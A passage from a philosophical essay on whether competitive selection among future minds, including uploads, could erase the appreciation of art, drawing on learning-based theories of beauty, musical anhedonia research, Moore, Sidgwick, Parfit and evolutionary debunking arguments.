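She likes the jazzy folk song best. The jazz would teach her more, but it is too hard to follow for now. After some years her m reaches 4, and jazz gives her 0 + 0, as folk songs once did. The jazzy folk song now gives her −2.5, partly because it pulls her model away from the music around her.

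The slides for a 2021 talk, *A computational model of aesthetic value*, show a simple version of the model fitting people's average beauty ratings for patterns that differed in symmetry and complexity. This is encouraging, but a model with adjustable parameters can often fit existing ratings.

### Curiosity without art

The two theories differ on what happens to a mind that has little left to learn. In Schmidhuber's theory, its reward falls to zero. Everything it knows is as beautiful as it can be, but none of it is interesting, so the mind has no reason to go to a concert. In Brielmann and Dayan's model, the mind loses only the pleasure of learning. The jazz listener can still enjoy the ease of familiar music, while strange music would only unsettle her. She might play the same few records forever and need no new music.

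A mind is unlikely to reach this point completely. No general method finds the shortest description of a set of data, so a mind could not usually know that it had finished. One version of Schmidhuber's measure also counts running time, treating a halving of the time as equal to saving one bit, so a mind could keep earning rewards for faster descriptions. Competitors would also keep inventing things for one another to learn.

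But none of that has to be art. Schmidhuber thinks artists and scientists enjoy the same reward, and differ mainly in that scientists can state exactly what they have discovered. If a trader enjoys finding a pattern in her rivals' prices as much as finding one in a fugue, and the prices also make her money, selection favours traders who study prices. Similarly, in Brielmann and Dayan's model, a bookkeeper who expects to see only invoices for the rest of his life would take pleasure in a clear invoice, and perhaps more in a slightly unusual one that prepared him for others.

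So curiosity without art could satisfy the minds in both theories. Van de Cruys, Bervoets and Moors observe that curiosity and appreciation seem inseparable in aesthetic experience. Even if they always go together, the trader and the bookkeeper have both without needing art.

It is also doubtful that every learning mind must be curious. Schmidhuber notes that many learning programs only analyse the data they receive, and that curiosity matters when a learner chooses what to look at next. An upload whose employer picked all her training material could learn a great deal without wanting to. A mind could also explore only when it expected the results to be useful, as a mining company drills test holes without enjoying them. Schmidhuber accepts that an ideal learner would discover the uses of curiosity by itself. He recommends building the drive in because real minds have limited computing power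 and may go a long time between rewards, so working out for themselves when to explore would be too slow. He also cites experiments in which programs with a built-in reward for curiosity collected other rewards faster.

That is a good reason to think d is above zero for curiosity, but a weaker one for enjoyment. The reward in a program is a number that changes what the program does next, and neither theory shows that a mind must feel anything when the number goes up.

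### People who do not enjoy music

Appreciation does not seem to come automatically with the ability to learn or perceive. Some people with normal hearing and a normal capacity for pleasure get almost nothing from music, a condition called specific musical anhedonia. In 2014, Ernest Mas-Herrero and colleagues described a group of healthy people with the condition. These people perceived music normally, but their bodies showed no response to music that others found moving. They responded to winning money in the usual way, so their reward system as a whole was working.

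*White Matter Correlates of Musical Anhedonia* describes an extreme case, a person known as BW. On a questionnaire about the rewards of music, the comparison group averaged 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and BW scored −9. On a second questionnaire, about physical pleasures in general, 21.7% of BW's answers to items unrelated to sound indicated a lack of pleasure, close to the comparison group's 16.8%. On items about sound, the figures were 90.9% for BW and 19.6% for the comparison group. BW's indifference therefore extended beyond music to other sounds.

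Even responses to music can be separated from one another. People with musical anhedonia get little or no pleasure from listening to music, but they feel as much pleasurable urge to move to a beat as other people do, according to *The pleasurable urge to move to music is unchanged in people with musical anhedonia*.

A few unusual people can show that two traits are separable, but selection can change later generations only if the difference is inherited. Bignardi and colleagues estimated how heritable music enjoyment is in their Swedish twins, who included 2,305 complete pairs and were between 37 and 64 years old. Scores for enjoying music correlated at 0.55 between identical twins and at 0.24 between fraternal twins. From that gap, they estimated that genes account for 54% of the variation in scores (95% confidence interval 51% to 58%). *Dimensions of music use motivations* cites an earlier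 study that found a similar range, 49% to 64%, for "musical sensibility."

Bignardi and colleagues then asked whether the genes that influence enjoyment of music are just those that influence musical perception or enjoyment of rewards in general. They had listening test results for 4,036 of the twins and questionnaire answers about other rewards for 8,719. About 70% of the genetic influence on enjoying music was independent of both. Genes shared with musical perception accounted for 12%, and genes shared with general sensitivity to reward for the other 18%.

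Plant and animal breeders use a simple equation to predict how quickly selection changes a trait:

R = h² × S

S is the difference between the parents' average, weighted by number of offspring, and the average of their whole generation. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation that comes from the genes parents pass on. R is the resulting change in the next generation's average. In the twin study, women averaged about 76 on a scale from 20 to 100, and men about 71. If parents averaged one point below their generation, their children would average about 0.54 points below it. If this continued and h² stayed the same, the average would drop ten points in about 19 generations, or a little under 500 years. If none of the variation were heritable, R would be zero, and the next generation would love music as much as the last, however few children music lovers had. Uploads that copied themselves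 exactly would pass on the whole difference, so the same drop would take ten rounds of copying.

The equation does not show that there is selection against the enjoyment of music. The large genetic variation in this enjoyment suggests that selection on it has been weak, because strong selection tends to deplete such variation. But if selection did start to act against musical pleasure, people could lose much of that pleasure without any dulling of their hearing or their enjoyment of food.

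For music, then, separation looks easy, but the evidence is much less informative about beauty in general. The twin study did not measure curiosity or how quickly people learn, and BW may still have loved paintings. To test the theories that tie beauty to learning, researchers would need to find people who learn normally but see no beauty in anything.

### Flowers and their visitors

A sense of beauty might also be hard for selection to remove if very different minds kept developing the same one. The physicist David Deutsch argues that flowers are evidence of such convergence. People find flowers beautiful, although flowers evolved to attract insects and people get no nectar from them.

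Deutsch's explanation, as summarised in The Independent's review of *The Beginning of Infinity*, starts from the difficulty of communicating between species. A moth can attract a mate with a single chemical because both moths inherit the same code, but a plant and an insect share no such code. According to Juan Ignacio Pérez's *Is beauty a criterion of truth?* (2023), Deutsch also argues that a flower's signal must be hard to forge. Deutsch concludes that the best way to communicate across species with a signal that is hard to forge is to use objective standards of beauty, which anyone can recognise, including humans.

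The last step is the weakest, because a signal can be hard to forge without being beautiful. Bold shapes and colours may stand out against green leaves to any eye that detects edges. Flowers can also attract pollinators without being honest or beautiful. Pérez mentions an orchid that attracts male bees by looking and smelling like a female bee, and some flowers attract flies by smelling of rotten meat. Garden flowers are poor evidence because people have bred plants for their looks for thousands of years.

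In *Humans Share More Preferences for Floral Phenotypes With Pollinators Than With Pests* (2021), Ruiz-Hernández, Joubert and colleagues crossed two species of snapdragon and offered the parents and four hybrid lines to bumblebees, human plant experts and thrips, tiny insects that damage the plants. According to Botany One's *Flowers That Please People May Also Please Pollinators*, the people and the bees both particularly liked one of the parent species and one hybrid, while the thrips were more attracted to other hybrids. This is roughly what Deutsch would expect, since flowers evolved to appeal to bees and not to pests. But with only six kinds of flower, people and bees could easily agree by chance or because both notice colour. The thrips' different preferences are also a problem for his argument if any visitor can recognise beauty.

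Deutsch's second argument is about cultures. In a chapter called *Why are Flowers Beautiful?*, he doubts that a culture could come to love art that met just any standard, and thinks only very exceptional standards could become the norm. He may be right about human cultures, but human memory could be the reason. The Scottish students who copied one another's drumming ended up with regular rhythms because those were easier to remember. A mind whose memory works differently might end up with something else.

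### Frog calls and human ears

Darwin thought that some animals "have nearly the same taste for the beautiful as we have." In *Humans share acoustic preferences with other animals*, James, Woolley and colleagues (2026) tested this with an online game. They collected 110 pairs of sounds from 16 species, including frogs, birds, insects and mammals. Earlier experiments had shown which sound in each pair the animals preferred. Female túngara frogs, for instance, choose a call with extra notes over a plain one about 84% of the time. The team then asked 4,196 people which sound they liked more.

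Over all the pairs, people agreed with the animals 54.0% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance, which was on the edge of statistical significance. Agreement rose to 56.4% where the animals preferred one sound by at least two to one, and to 59.5% where they preferred it by at least three to one. People also answered 51 milliseconds faster when they agreed with the animals. These effects are small, but even when the same person heard the same pair twice, they gave the same answer only 63% of the time.

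People and animals both liked added trills, clicks and chucks. People and Pacific field crickets both preferred the old chirping song to the new purring one. But zebra finches preferred the songs of males that had learned from a tutor, while people preferred the songs of males that had grown up without one. James and colleagues found no single feature of sound that predicted the choices of both people and animals. People tended to like lower pitches, and the animals tended to like brighter and shorter sounds. Tamra Mendelson, a biologist who was not involved in the study, told Rott (2026), in *humans and animals find the same sounds beautiful*, that in many cases human and animal preferences do not match.

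The researchers' main explanation is that hearing works in similar ways across species, so sounds that strongly stimulate one kind of ear tend to stimulate others. UT Austin's *Which Mating Call to Choose?* supports this with the example of frog-eating bats and blood-sucking flies, which are looking for food but also prefer the more complex frog calls.

The agreement between people and frogs is more encouraging for uploads, which would start with human hearing, than for an AI system that had never had ears and so would not share the reason for that agreement. Choosing a sound also doesn't show that the chooser enjoys it. Pérez reports the philosopher Anthony O'Hear's warning that similar brain circuits do not establish similar experiences.

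### Elegant equations

Mathematics may be a better place to look for agreement, because it doesn't depend on ears or eyes. The theory of compression gives a reason to expect some. If two minds write their descriptions in different programming languages, each can use the other's by adding a fixed translation program. So the shortest descriptions in the two languages differ in length by at most the length of a translator, however long the data are. Over a long enough history, two ideal minds would largely agree about which worlds were simple.

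Real minds, unlike ideal ones, can miss patterns. The digits of π look random to a learner who only counts how often each digit appears, but a very short program produces all of them. One mind could find the digits beautiful while another that worked just as hard saw only noise. Schmidhuber makes the same point about Arnold Schoenberg's twelve-tone music, which people trained in its rules tend to appreciate more than others do.

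Many scientists nevertheless treat beauty as a sign of truth. In an interview for the series Why Are We Here?, one of them calls it "not a bad guide" but admits that a beautiful idea can be wrong. If beauty is a reliable guide, a sense of beauty helps a mind find good theories, and losing it would make that mind worse at science. In the test, d would then be large, and appreciation would be more than a by-product.

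The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder argues in *Lost in Math* (2018) that beauty is not a reliable guide to truth. She thinks her colleagues have spent decades favouring theories that look simple, natural and elegant, even though nature need not match their taste. Many of them expected the Large Hadron Collider to find the new particles that supersymmetry predicts, partly because they found the theory beautiful, but the collider had found none by the time the book appeared. Beauty misled earlier scientists too. In 1596 Johannes Kepler proposed a beautiful but incorrect explanation for the spacing of the planets, in which the five regular solids were nested inside one another.

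Her criticism fits the learning theories quite well. Physicists learn their taste from theories that have already succeeded, so an idea can feel elegant because it resembles the last good one. This taste helps them make more discoveries of the same kind but hinders them in making different ones. Physicists also have much the same training, so their agreement about which equations are beautiful is weak evidence of what an independent mind would admire.

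Mathematicians run less risk of being misled by beauty, because a proof can show that a beautiful conjecture is true. Beauty mostly helps them decide what to work on. But a mind in competition could decide in other ways, such as by counting the assumptions in each theory or recording which kinds of problem had led to useful results. If these methods worked as well as a feeling for elegance, a mathematician who lost that feeling would be at no disadvantage. If they worked less well, selection would favour mathematicians who found some proofs beautiful, whether or not they listened to music.

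## What exactly would be lost

A world of mathematicians who admired proofs but never listened to music would have lost art without losing all sense of beauty. Four imagined futures help distinguish this loss from others.

### Four futures

In the advertising future, music plays everywhere, but firms produce it only to sell things and nobody conscious hears it. Programs compose the jingles, and other programs place more orders when the jingles play. Bostrom describes one way consciousness might disappear from an economy. Uploads that already hired modules for arithmetic and language might hire them for personal decisions too, and those who kept these tasks for themselves would fall behind. The resulting society might contain structures far cleverer than any human, but nobody who could benefit from its wealth.

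In the archive future, a vault holds every painting, score and film in perfect condition, and nobody is left to open it. The Chauvet paintings also went unseen for thousands of years, but people eventually found them. An archive that someone might open one day is obviously useful, so to test whether works matter by themselves, we have to suppose that nobody ever will.

The proof-lovers make no art but delight in proofs and landscapes. They might find it hard to avoid making art, since one who rewrote a proof so that her colleagues would enjoy its elegance would already be making a little.

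The alien artists have composers, audiences and critics, who argue about new works as passionately as people did. But their works might be year-long patterns of radio waves that no human could appreciate.

| Future | Making | Works | Appreciation | Aesthetic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Only if art need not aim at appreciation | Only in the same sense | None | Only if unheard music has value |
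| Archive | None | All of them | None | Only if unseen works have value |
| Proof-lovers | None, or very little | Old ones at most | Yes | Yes, but of fewer kinds |
| Alien artists | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless value depends on human taste |

The last column depends on where aesthetic value lies, which philosophers dispute.

### Beauty that nobody sees

In *Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that nobody would consider it rational to create beauty in nature if no one could ever contemplate it. He said that people who call beauty objective usually mean that one standard of beauty holds for all minds, not that beauty exists apart from every mind. On his view, a painting is worth producing only because someone might look at it, even if the painter never thinks about her audience.

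G. E. Moore replied that he did consider it rational. In *Hedonism*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), he asks readers to imagine two worlds. One combines everything they most admire, such as mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars, in perfect proportion. The other is a heap of filth with no redeeming feature. No human has ever seen either world or ever could. Moore still thought it better for the beautiful one to exist. He thought people would have a duty to produce it if they could achieve nothing better.

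His instructions are hard to follow, though. Anyone who pictures the heap of filth is in a sense looking at it, and her disgust may explain her preference.

Moore accepted that in any real choice some greater good would come before unseen beauty. In *The Ideal*, a later chapter of the same book, he conceded that the value of beauty without an observer is "so small as to be negligible" compared with the value of being conscious of it. If nobody will ever open the archive, Moore would consider it slightly better than a landfill, and Sidgwick would consider it no better. They would judge the unheard jingles the same way, if any were beautiful.

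Beardsley took a thing's aesthetic value to be its capacity to gratify, so he would have to say that the archive keeps all of its aesthetic value. But a cake in a world with no one to eat it would also still be delicious, in the sense that anyone who tasted it would like it, and that is no reason to bake one. The works in the archive could be beautiful in the same sense without making the world much better.

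### The parts of enjoyment

If unseen beauty matters so little, nearly all the value must involve experience. Sidgwick thought happiness, or "desirable consciousness" in a broad sense, was what mattered in experience. He observed that people generally praise beauty in proportion to the pleasure it gives. He recommended pursuing beauty for its own sake, since people who aim only at happiness tend to miss much of it, but he ultimately judged art's worth by happiness.

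Bostrom's workers, who might love their repetitive labour, are a difficult case for this view. If they were as happy as an equal number of concert-goers, Sidgwick would have to say that their world was just as good. Bostrom considers a world of nothing but drudgery radically impoverished, even if the workers are conscious. But anyone who agrees with him should be able to say how much happiness is worth giving up for beauty. Sidgwick looked for a systematic answer and found none that he thought deserved serious consideration.

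Moore answers that enjoying beauty is a complex whole, which can be worth far more than the sum of its parts. Someone who enjoys Beethoven's Fifth Symphony is aware of the notes and of the melodies and harmonies they form, and also feels an emotion that suits them. The emotion without the music would be worth little or nothing, and so would accurate hearing without the emotion. The same emotion directed at something ugly would often be positively bad. So Moore could say that the worker's pleasure is worth less than the listener's because of what each takes pleasure in. But he has no scale to offer Sidgwick and relies on careful reflection about each case.

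If Moore is right, competition could destroy most of the value of art by removing just one part of the experience. If everyone in a population had musical anhedonia, they might keep their orchestras as signals, but without the pleasure, concerts would lose nearly everything that made them worth attending.

Moore adds true belief as a further part. He imagines a man who spends eternity enjoying beautiful scenery and admirable company that he wrongly believes to be real. Moore judges this much worse than a universe in which the man's beliefs are true. This criticism does not apply to fiction, because readers of novels do not believe that the stories are real. Likewise, it would apply to uploads who hiked through simulated mountains only if they thought the mountains were real.

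This part of the account favours the proof-lovers. Moore thought that contemplating a real scene was better than contemplating an equally beautiful painted one, and that the world would improve if equally beautiful real things replaced the best representational art. By his standards, minds that had lost landscape painting but kept landscapes would have kept the better of the two.

Descendants who enjoyed mountains and proofs but not art would still lose a good deal. Moore held that different kinds of beauty call for different emotions, and that each emotion is part of a separate good. A mountain or a proof rarely evokes the mixture of pity and amusement that a comic novel can. These descendants might also find less to love in one another. Moore ranked affection between people above the love of beauty, but he thought that much of what people admire in a friend is how she responds to beautiful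 things.

### Mozart and muzak

A defender of Bostrom's all-work future might argue that a vast population of uploads, each with a life just worth living, could have more total happiness than a smaller population of art-lovers.

In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1986) considered an extreme trade of this sort. He imagined an enormous population whose lives contain nothing bad and very little good, only "muzak and potatoes". If a larger sum of happiness is always better, a large enough population like this is better than ten billion people with excellent lives, just as a vast heap of bottles with one drop of milk in each might hold the most milk. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion and looked for a way to reject it.

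He starts with a single life. He would choose another 100 years of extremely high quality over an endless life of muzak and potatoes. Every day of the endless life would be worth living, but he denies that any number of those days could add up to something as good as the 100 years.

To extend this to whole worlds, Parfit appeals to what he calls the best things in life, which include the best creative activity, aesthetic experience and relationships. He imagines a world that changes in steps. At each step the best-off people lose a little and an equally large group of worse-off people gains much more, so each change looks like an improvement. But the world loses Mozart's music first, then Haydn's, then Venice, then Verona. Near the end, the best thing left is a bad performance of Ravel's *Boléro*, and then an even worse one. It would be absurd to refuse great benefits to the worst-off people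 to save a bad *Boléro*, so anyone who wants to stop the decline has to object near the top, when the world loses Mozart. The view that would justify this objection, which Parfit calls Perfectionism, is that losing one of the best things in life can make a change bad even if it brings people a great net benefit.

A perfectionist may care more about whether the best things exist than about how many people have them. Parfit finds the crowded world less repugnant if everyone has one of the best experiences once in a lifetime and muzak the rest of the time. A perfectionist might therefore be fairly content if art-lovers became a tiny but secure minority, an outcome Bostrom would count as a disaster.

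The main objection is that the quality of music declines gradually from Mozart to muzak. Haydn is nearly as good as Mozart, other composers are nearly as good as Haydn, and so on down. If enough slightly worse music could always make up for losing slightly better music, then enough muzak could make up for losing Mozart.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *Value Superiority*, call one good "weakly superior" to another if some amount of it is better than any amount of the other. They prove that if Mozart is weakly superior to muzak, and a finite series of goods, each slightly worse than the last, connects the two, then some good in the series must be weakly superior to the next, even though the next is only slightly worse.

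An example adapted from *On Millian Discontinuities* shows this with three kinds of music. Suppose hearing one piece by Mozart is worth 5, one by Haydn 3 and one piece of muzak 2, and each further piece of the same kind adds half as much as the one before. Three pieces by Haydn (3 + 1.5 + 0.75 = 5.25) are then better than one by Mozart, and three pieces of muzak (3.5) are better than one by Haydn. Yet no amount of muzak reaches 4, so it cannot match even one piece by Mozart. There is still a sharp break between Haydn and Mozart, because no amount of Haydn reaches 6, while two pieces by Mozart are worth 7.5. If the series included many more composers, neighbours would be almost equally good, and a break between any two of them would look arbitrary.

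Parfit (2016), in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, rejected the view that the value of extra lives shrinks in this way, because the same view would be indefensible for suffering. One more person's agony would matter no less because many others were already in agony. He argued instead that many comparisons of value are imprecise. A fairly successful writer's life might be no worse than a doctor's, and the doctor's no worse than a slightly more successful writer's, even though the first writer's life is worse than the second's. Similarly, each small loss of quality, with a gain in numbers, might leave the world neither better nor worse, while the whole decline from Mozart to muzak left it much worse.

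Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024), in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, examine a refinement by the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz. In it, each larger and slightly worse-off population is "almost better" than the one before, meaning that nearly all reasonable ways of weighing quality against numbers favour it. This explains why each step is so tempting. But if people ought to choose whatever is almost better, which Arrhenius and Stefánsson find plausible enough, they would still end up, step by step, with muzak.

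Parfit admitted that Perfectionism seemed to him "at times, crazy", and he refused to rank preventing great suffering wholly below preserving the best things in life. His argument gives a reason to doubt that numbers alone could make up for losing nearly all great art, but it does not show how much art a world needs or what sacrifice would be too great.

In 2016 he also corrected his description of the drab world. If people like us had only muzak and potatoes, some of them could still make their lives fairly good by composing long poems in their heads, and some political prisoners have lived fairly well in solitary confinement. He therefore supposed that the drab lives belonged to beings much simpler than humans. Poverty could thus close our descendants' concert halls without ending art, but selection that produced minds unable to compose or enjoy a poem would do more lasting damage.

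### Nightingales and toads

Costly display may persist even if minds can be inspected, but Bostrom points out that it might not be worth having. One of his examples is the potlatch, at which Kwakiutl chiefs destroyed their property. He thinks humour, music and poetry plausibly improve human life even apart from their social benefits, but he doubts that fashion does, or the macho posturing that leads to gang violence and military bravado. Future signals might be beautiful, like the nightingale's song, or not, like the toad's croak.

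One way to tell valuable display from waste is to imagine that everyone already knows what the display is meant to show. A chief would then achieve nothing by burning his property to prove his wealth, but people could still enjoy a skilful singer's song. Moore used a similar method, asking what value a thing would have in complete isolation.

The test applies to parts of an activity as well as to the whole. Potlatches also included dances and carved masks, which guests could admire regardless of who was richest. A well-cut coat looks no worse the year after it goes out of fashion, so an owner who replaces it with an equally handsome one is paying only for what the new coat signals. Gilding a concert hall may display a sponsor's wealth without making the quartet sound better. If competition rewarded only proof of wealth, sponsors might keep paying for the gilding but stop paying for the quartet.

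A display can pass the test and still use too many resources. A beautiful festival that used up a town's food for the winter would be a mistake. We would again have to answer Sidgwick's question about how much happiness to give up for beauty.

The toad is a harder case than the chief. The túngara frogs that prefer extra notes evidently notice differences that many people would miss. If a female toad enjoys a croak, it has some value that human listeners overlook, but if she feels nothing, it is only a useful noise. We can't tell which is true from how dull the croak sounds to us, and the same would apply to descendants whose music sounded to us like croaking.

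### Art that no human could enjoy

If future art is judged by whether it pleases people as they are now, the alien artists' work isn't worth keeping, however much they love it. The same standard would have condemned much of the art people now admire. If the taste of listeners raised on folk songs had been the permanent standard for music, developing jazz would have been a mistake.

A very permissive standard has the opposite problem, because almost any future would meet it. If anything descended from human music counts as art, so do jingles that nobody hears. If anything that descendants enjoy counts, so does any drudgery that Bostrom's workers enjoy. Learning that art had survived would then tell us almost nothing.

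A defensible middle standard has to say what must stay the same while styles and senses change. Moore offers a start by defining the beautiful as whatever it is good in itself to contemplate with admiration. He denies that any single characteristic makes things beautiful, so alien art would not need melody or colour. He also thought that anything a considerable number of people find beautiful probably has some beautiful quality. That seems reasonable for human beings with varied lives and independent opinions, but less so for designed minds, because a designer could make a billion of them admire any object, such as a brick.

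The standard should at least require consciousness. Bostrom expects that most people would value alien minds as complex as human ones only if they thought those minds could be conscious. This requirement rules out the advertising future. The standard should also require an audience that attends to works at least partly for their own sake, and would still want them if they no longer brought status or income.

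Their enjoyment must also depend on how a work is put together. If they responded the same way however the work was changed, they would be getting pleasure in its presence without appreciating it. They should be able to miss things, as someone can hear every note of Beethoven's Fifth without noticing the harmonies, and to improve with practice. A worker who savours an ingenious method of calculation, a little like the proof-lovers, meets this requirement, but one who is equally pleased by any rise in output does not.

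Finally, outsiders would need a way to check these things without sharing the taste. Otherwise, anyone could excuse the disappearance of human art by claiming that something wonderful but incomprehensible had replaced it. Outsiders could alter a work and see whether the audience noticed, or find out whether newcomers learned to tell good works from bad ones. A person deaf from birth could use such methods to learn a good deal about whether a concert audience was listening.

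The standard need not rank alien works precisely against human ones. Parfit doubts that either Bach or Einstein was the greater genius, but Bach was clearly a greater genius than many bad scientists. Human critics could likewise be unable to say whether an alien masterpiece was better than Mozart's music, but still have good reason to think it better than muzak.

If Mozart's music disappeared, even a new masterpiece would not restore what was lost. Moore held that the qualities that distinguish a beautiful thing are as essential to its beauty as those it shares with other things. He allowed that something entirely unknown might be better than any good people know, but he saw no reason to assume that a world would be better without the goods they have. Descendants could make art that no human would understand and still keep Mozart's scores and a few minds able to enjoy them.

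## Whether evolutionary origins undermine aesthetic value

If people love music because their ancestors used it to win mates, keeping Mozart's scores and a few minds able to enjoy them might seem pointless once nobody needs a mate. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, describes a similar unease about physical beauty. It is hard to admire a face without reservation while believing that the admiration evolved to pick out mates who were fertile, healthy and free of parasites.

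Some philosophers have turned this unease into a debunking argument, which aims to show that a belief loses its support once people know what caused it.

### The argument in steps

Applied to beauty, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Natural selection shaped the responses that lead people to judge things beautiful.
2. It did so without regard to whether those things really were beautiful.
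3. A response formed without regard to the truth gives no support to a judgement that rests on it.
4. So people's judgements of beauty lack support.

The third premise is the least controversial. Someone who tosses a coin to decide whether a painting is a genuine Rembrandt has no reason to trust the result. Kahane calls processes like this "off track". Every belief has causes, so finding one does not by itself discredit the belief. The debunker must show that the cause was unrelated to the truth and that it ruled out a better cause. Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a more gifted musician, but that does not discredit the theory of relativity, because he also had good reasons for believing it.

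An off-track influence can be partial. Suppose that half of all pieces of music are beautiful, and that a discerning listener likes 90% of the beautiful ones and 10% of the rest. If she likes a piece, there is a 90% chance that it is beautiful. If she liked half of all pieces at random, the chance would be 50%, and her liking a piece would be no evidence of its beauty. If each of her responses were equally likely to come from discernment or from chance, the chance that a piece she likes is beautiful would be 70%. Kahane makes a similar point about values in general, arguing that if evolution influenced only some of our evaluative beliefs, and we can roughly tell which, we should lower our confidence in proportion.

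Even a completely successful debunking argument would show only that people have no good reason to think anything is beautiful, which leaves open whether anything is. Kahane also points out that both sides of a dispute can be open to debunking. If a long competition produced descendants who saw no beauty in anything, selection would have shaped their indifference regardless of whether it was correct, just as it shaped the human sense of beauty, so they could not treat it as a discovery that humans had been wrong.

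### Realism and subjectivism

The second premise assumes that there is a truth about beauty for selection to disregard. According to Evers, in *Aesthetic non-naturalism*, aesthetic realists believe that there are facts about beauty that do not depend on anyone's beliefs, attitudes or feelings, and that judgements of beauty represent those facts. Subjectivists think that a thing's beauty depends on the responses of those who judge it. On the simplest version, a song is beautiful to a listener if she enjoys it. On a more careful version, it is beautiful to her if she would enjoy it if she heard it properly and knew more about it, so she can be wrong about a song that bored her the first time.

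Kahane argues that evolutionary debunking makes sense only against realists. If human responses are what make things beautiful, selection cannot have led those responses away from the truth about beauty. The argument can therefore target a realist's belief that Mozart's music is beautiful, but a subjectivist who loves Mozart can accept any account of why humans have music. At most, a causal story could threaten her beliefs about what she enjoys or would enjoy, for instance if she thinks she enjoys opera but really enjoys being seen there.

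This protection has a drawback. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, considers two communities whose attitudes give the word "good" different meanings. They talk past each other, and neither can accuse the other of a mistake. If the same is true of "beautiful", humans could still love Mozart, but they could not say that descendants bored by him were missing anything.

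Evers thinks most philosophers of art have reason to treat realism as the starting point. People argue about beauty and claim to know that the Alhambra is beautiful, and their pleasure in beautiful things seems to them deserved. Evers quotes Malcolm Budd, who thinks it would be absurd to deny that Bach's *Art of Fugue* is a finer piece than some notes Budd scrambled together in a minute. A subjectivist can reply that almost everyone who listened carefully to both would prefer the Bach.

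People outside philosophy mostly seem to reject realism about beauty. In *De Pulchritudine non est Disputandum?* (2019), Florian Cova and colleagues surveyed more than 2,000 people in 19 countries about disagreements over beauty. Answers varied by country, but most people did not regard those who disagreed with them as mistaken. Philosophers since Hume and Kant had generally assumed that common sense favoured realism.

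Evers accepts that the surveys suggest most people are subjectivists about aesthetic value, but doubts that they settle what people are committed to. Many of the studies contrast taste with scientific fact, which may lead people to theorise about taste instead of talking about it as they ordinarily do. Someone who tells a researcher that beauty is in the eye of the beholder may still be indignant when a friend is bored by her favourite film. Surveys of opinion also cannot show whether realism is true. But if most people are subjectivists, the debunking argument challenges a belief that most people do not hold.

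### Street's dilemma

Street argues against realism about value in general. Her main examples are judgements about survival, family, gratitude and punishment, not art. She asks how the pressures that shaped our values relate to the independent truths realists believe in, and thinks neither possible answer is acceptable.

One answer is that selection's influence on our values has no relation to the evaluative truths realists believe in. Street compares forming values this way to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which would arrive only by luck. Realists may reply that people can steer by reflecting on their values, as a critic corrects her first impressions by listening again. Street answers that reflection always tests some value judgements against others, and selection influenced those too. A critic who rejects a sentimental song as predictable is relying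 on a taste for surprise, which selection may also have shaped.

The other answer is that selection favoured people who could recognise the truth about value. Street considers this a poor scientific hypothesis, because it is simpler to say that certain judgements made our ancestors behave in ways that left more offspring, whether or not the judgements were true. Parents who thought they should care for their children tended to do so, and so more of those children survived. Her explanation can also account for tendencies that many people now reject, such as favouring one's own group over outsiders. To explain that tendency, a defender of the rival hypothesis would have to claim that outsiders really deserve worse treatment.

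Her reasoning extends easily to beauty. If people who liked the look of clean water or a healthy face moved towards them, they benefited from the water and the mate. Adding that the water was truly beautiful would not improve the explanation.

A realist could avoid the extra fact by identifying beauty with some natural feature, such as a hidden order that helps a mind to learn. Selection might well have favoured minds that noticed order. Deutsch's claim that bees and people recognise the same standard in flowers would also help the realist, if it were correct. But Street thinks such proposals only postpone the difficulty, because someone still has to judge that beauty consists in order, and selection may have influenced that judgement too.

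Realists are most vulnerable to the evolutionary challenge if they think that beauty is unlike anything the sciences study and has no effects. Evers defends this view and names Moore as one of the few philosophers who have held it openly. If beauty has no effects, natural selection cannot have responded to it, but a music teacher cannot respond to it either. Any complete causal account of taste would therefore leave beauty out, whether or not taste evolved.

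Evers sets this problem aside because moral philosophers have already discussed it for moral facts. One common defence compares ethics with mathematics. Numbers don't cause anything either, yet people have good reasons for their mathematical beliefs. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* argues that a purely empirical explanation of competent mathematical beliefs would be incomplete and misleading, and that the same may be true of ethics. The comparison is weaker for taste. Mathematicians can check one another's proofs line by line, whereas judgements of beauty usually rest on pleasure, and Evers accepts that pleasure and beauty can each occur without the other. A realist therefore needs some reason to think that pleasure is a guide to beauty at all.

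### How much selection explains

Researchers still disagree about why humans make and enjoy art, so the first premise may seem premature. Even the standard animal example, the peacock's tail, is disputed. Darwin thought peahens had shaped it by choosing the males they found beautiful. Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently, thought selection was too harsh to allow such frivolous choices. *Another Darwinian Aesthetics* (Wilson, 2016) describes a Japanese team that watched peafowl for eight years, found little variation among the males' tails, and suspected that the females were choosing on some other basis.

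Street admits that her evolutionary claims are speculative. Kahane replies that the debunker needs some evolutionary account to be correct but does not need to know which one. He adds that the debunker's case is even stronger if a response arose through genetic drift or as a by-product, because such processes are more like tossing a coin.

A by-product of evolution can still be reliable. The ability to prove theorems about prime numbers can hardly have helped anyone on the savannah, so it is probably a by-product of more practical kinds of reasoning, and it is reliable because that reasoning is. The sense of beauty might inherit some of the same reliability, at least about proofs, if it came from an ability to find real patterns, but not if it came from a runaway preference for long tails. The choice between these rival accounts therefore matters, and nobody can yet make it with confidence.

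A further difficulty is that selection may explain why people have tastes without explaining particular judgements. When Wallace caught a magnificent orange and black butterfly, his heart pounded, he nearly fainted, and he had a headache for the rest of the day. He wrote that only a naturalist could understand his excitement. An evolved liking for bright colours may be part of the explanation, but so are his years of studying insects. A love of Beethoven's late quartets is even further from anything selection could have favoured directly, since it depends on a musical tradition a few centuries old and on a good deal of listening.

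Street doubts that people inherit full judgements. She thinks selection shaped simpler tendencies, which then influenced the judgements. The twin studies of musical enjoyment are consistent with this view. But the more steps there are between a tendency and a judgement, the more other things can influence the judgement, including whatever careful listeners notice in Beethoven's quartets. The debunking argument is therefore much weaker when applied to the quartets than when applied to the appeal of a symmetrical face, where it is strong.

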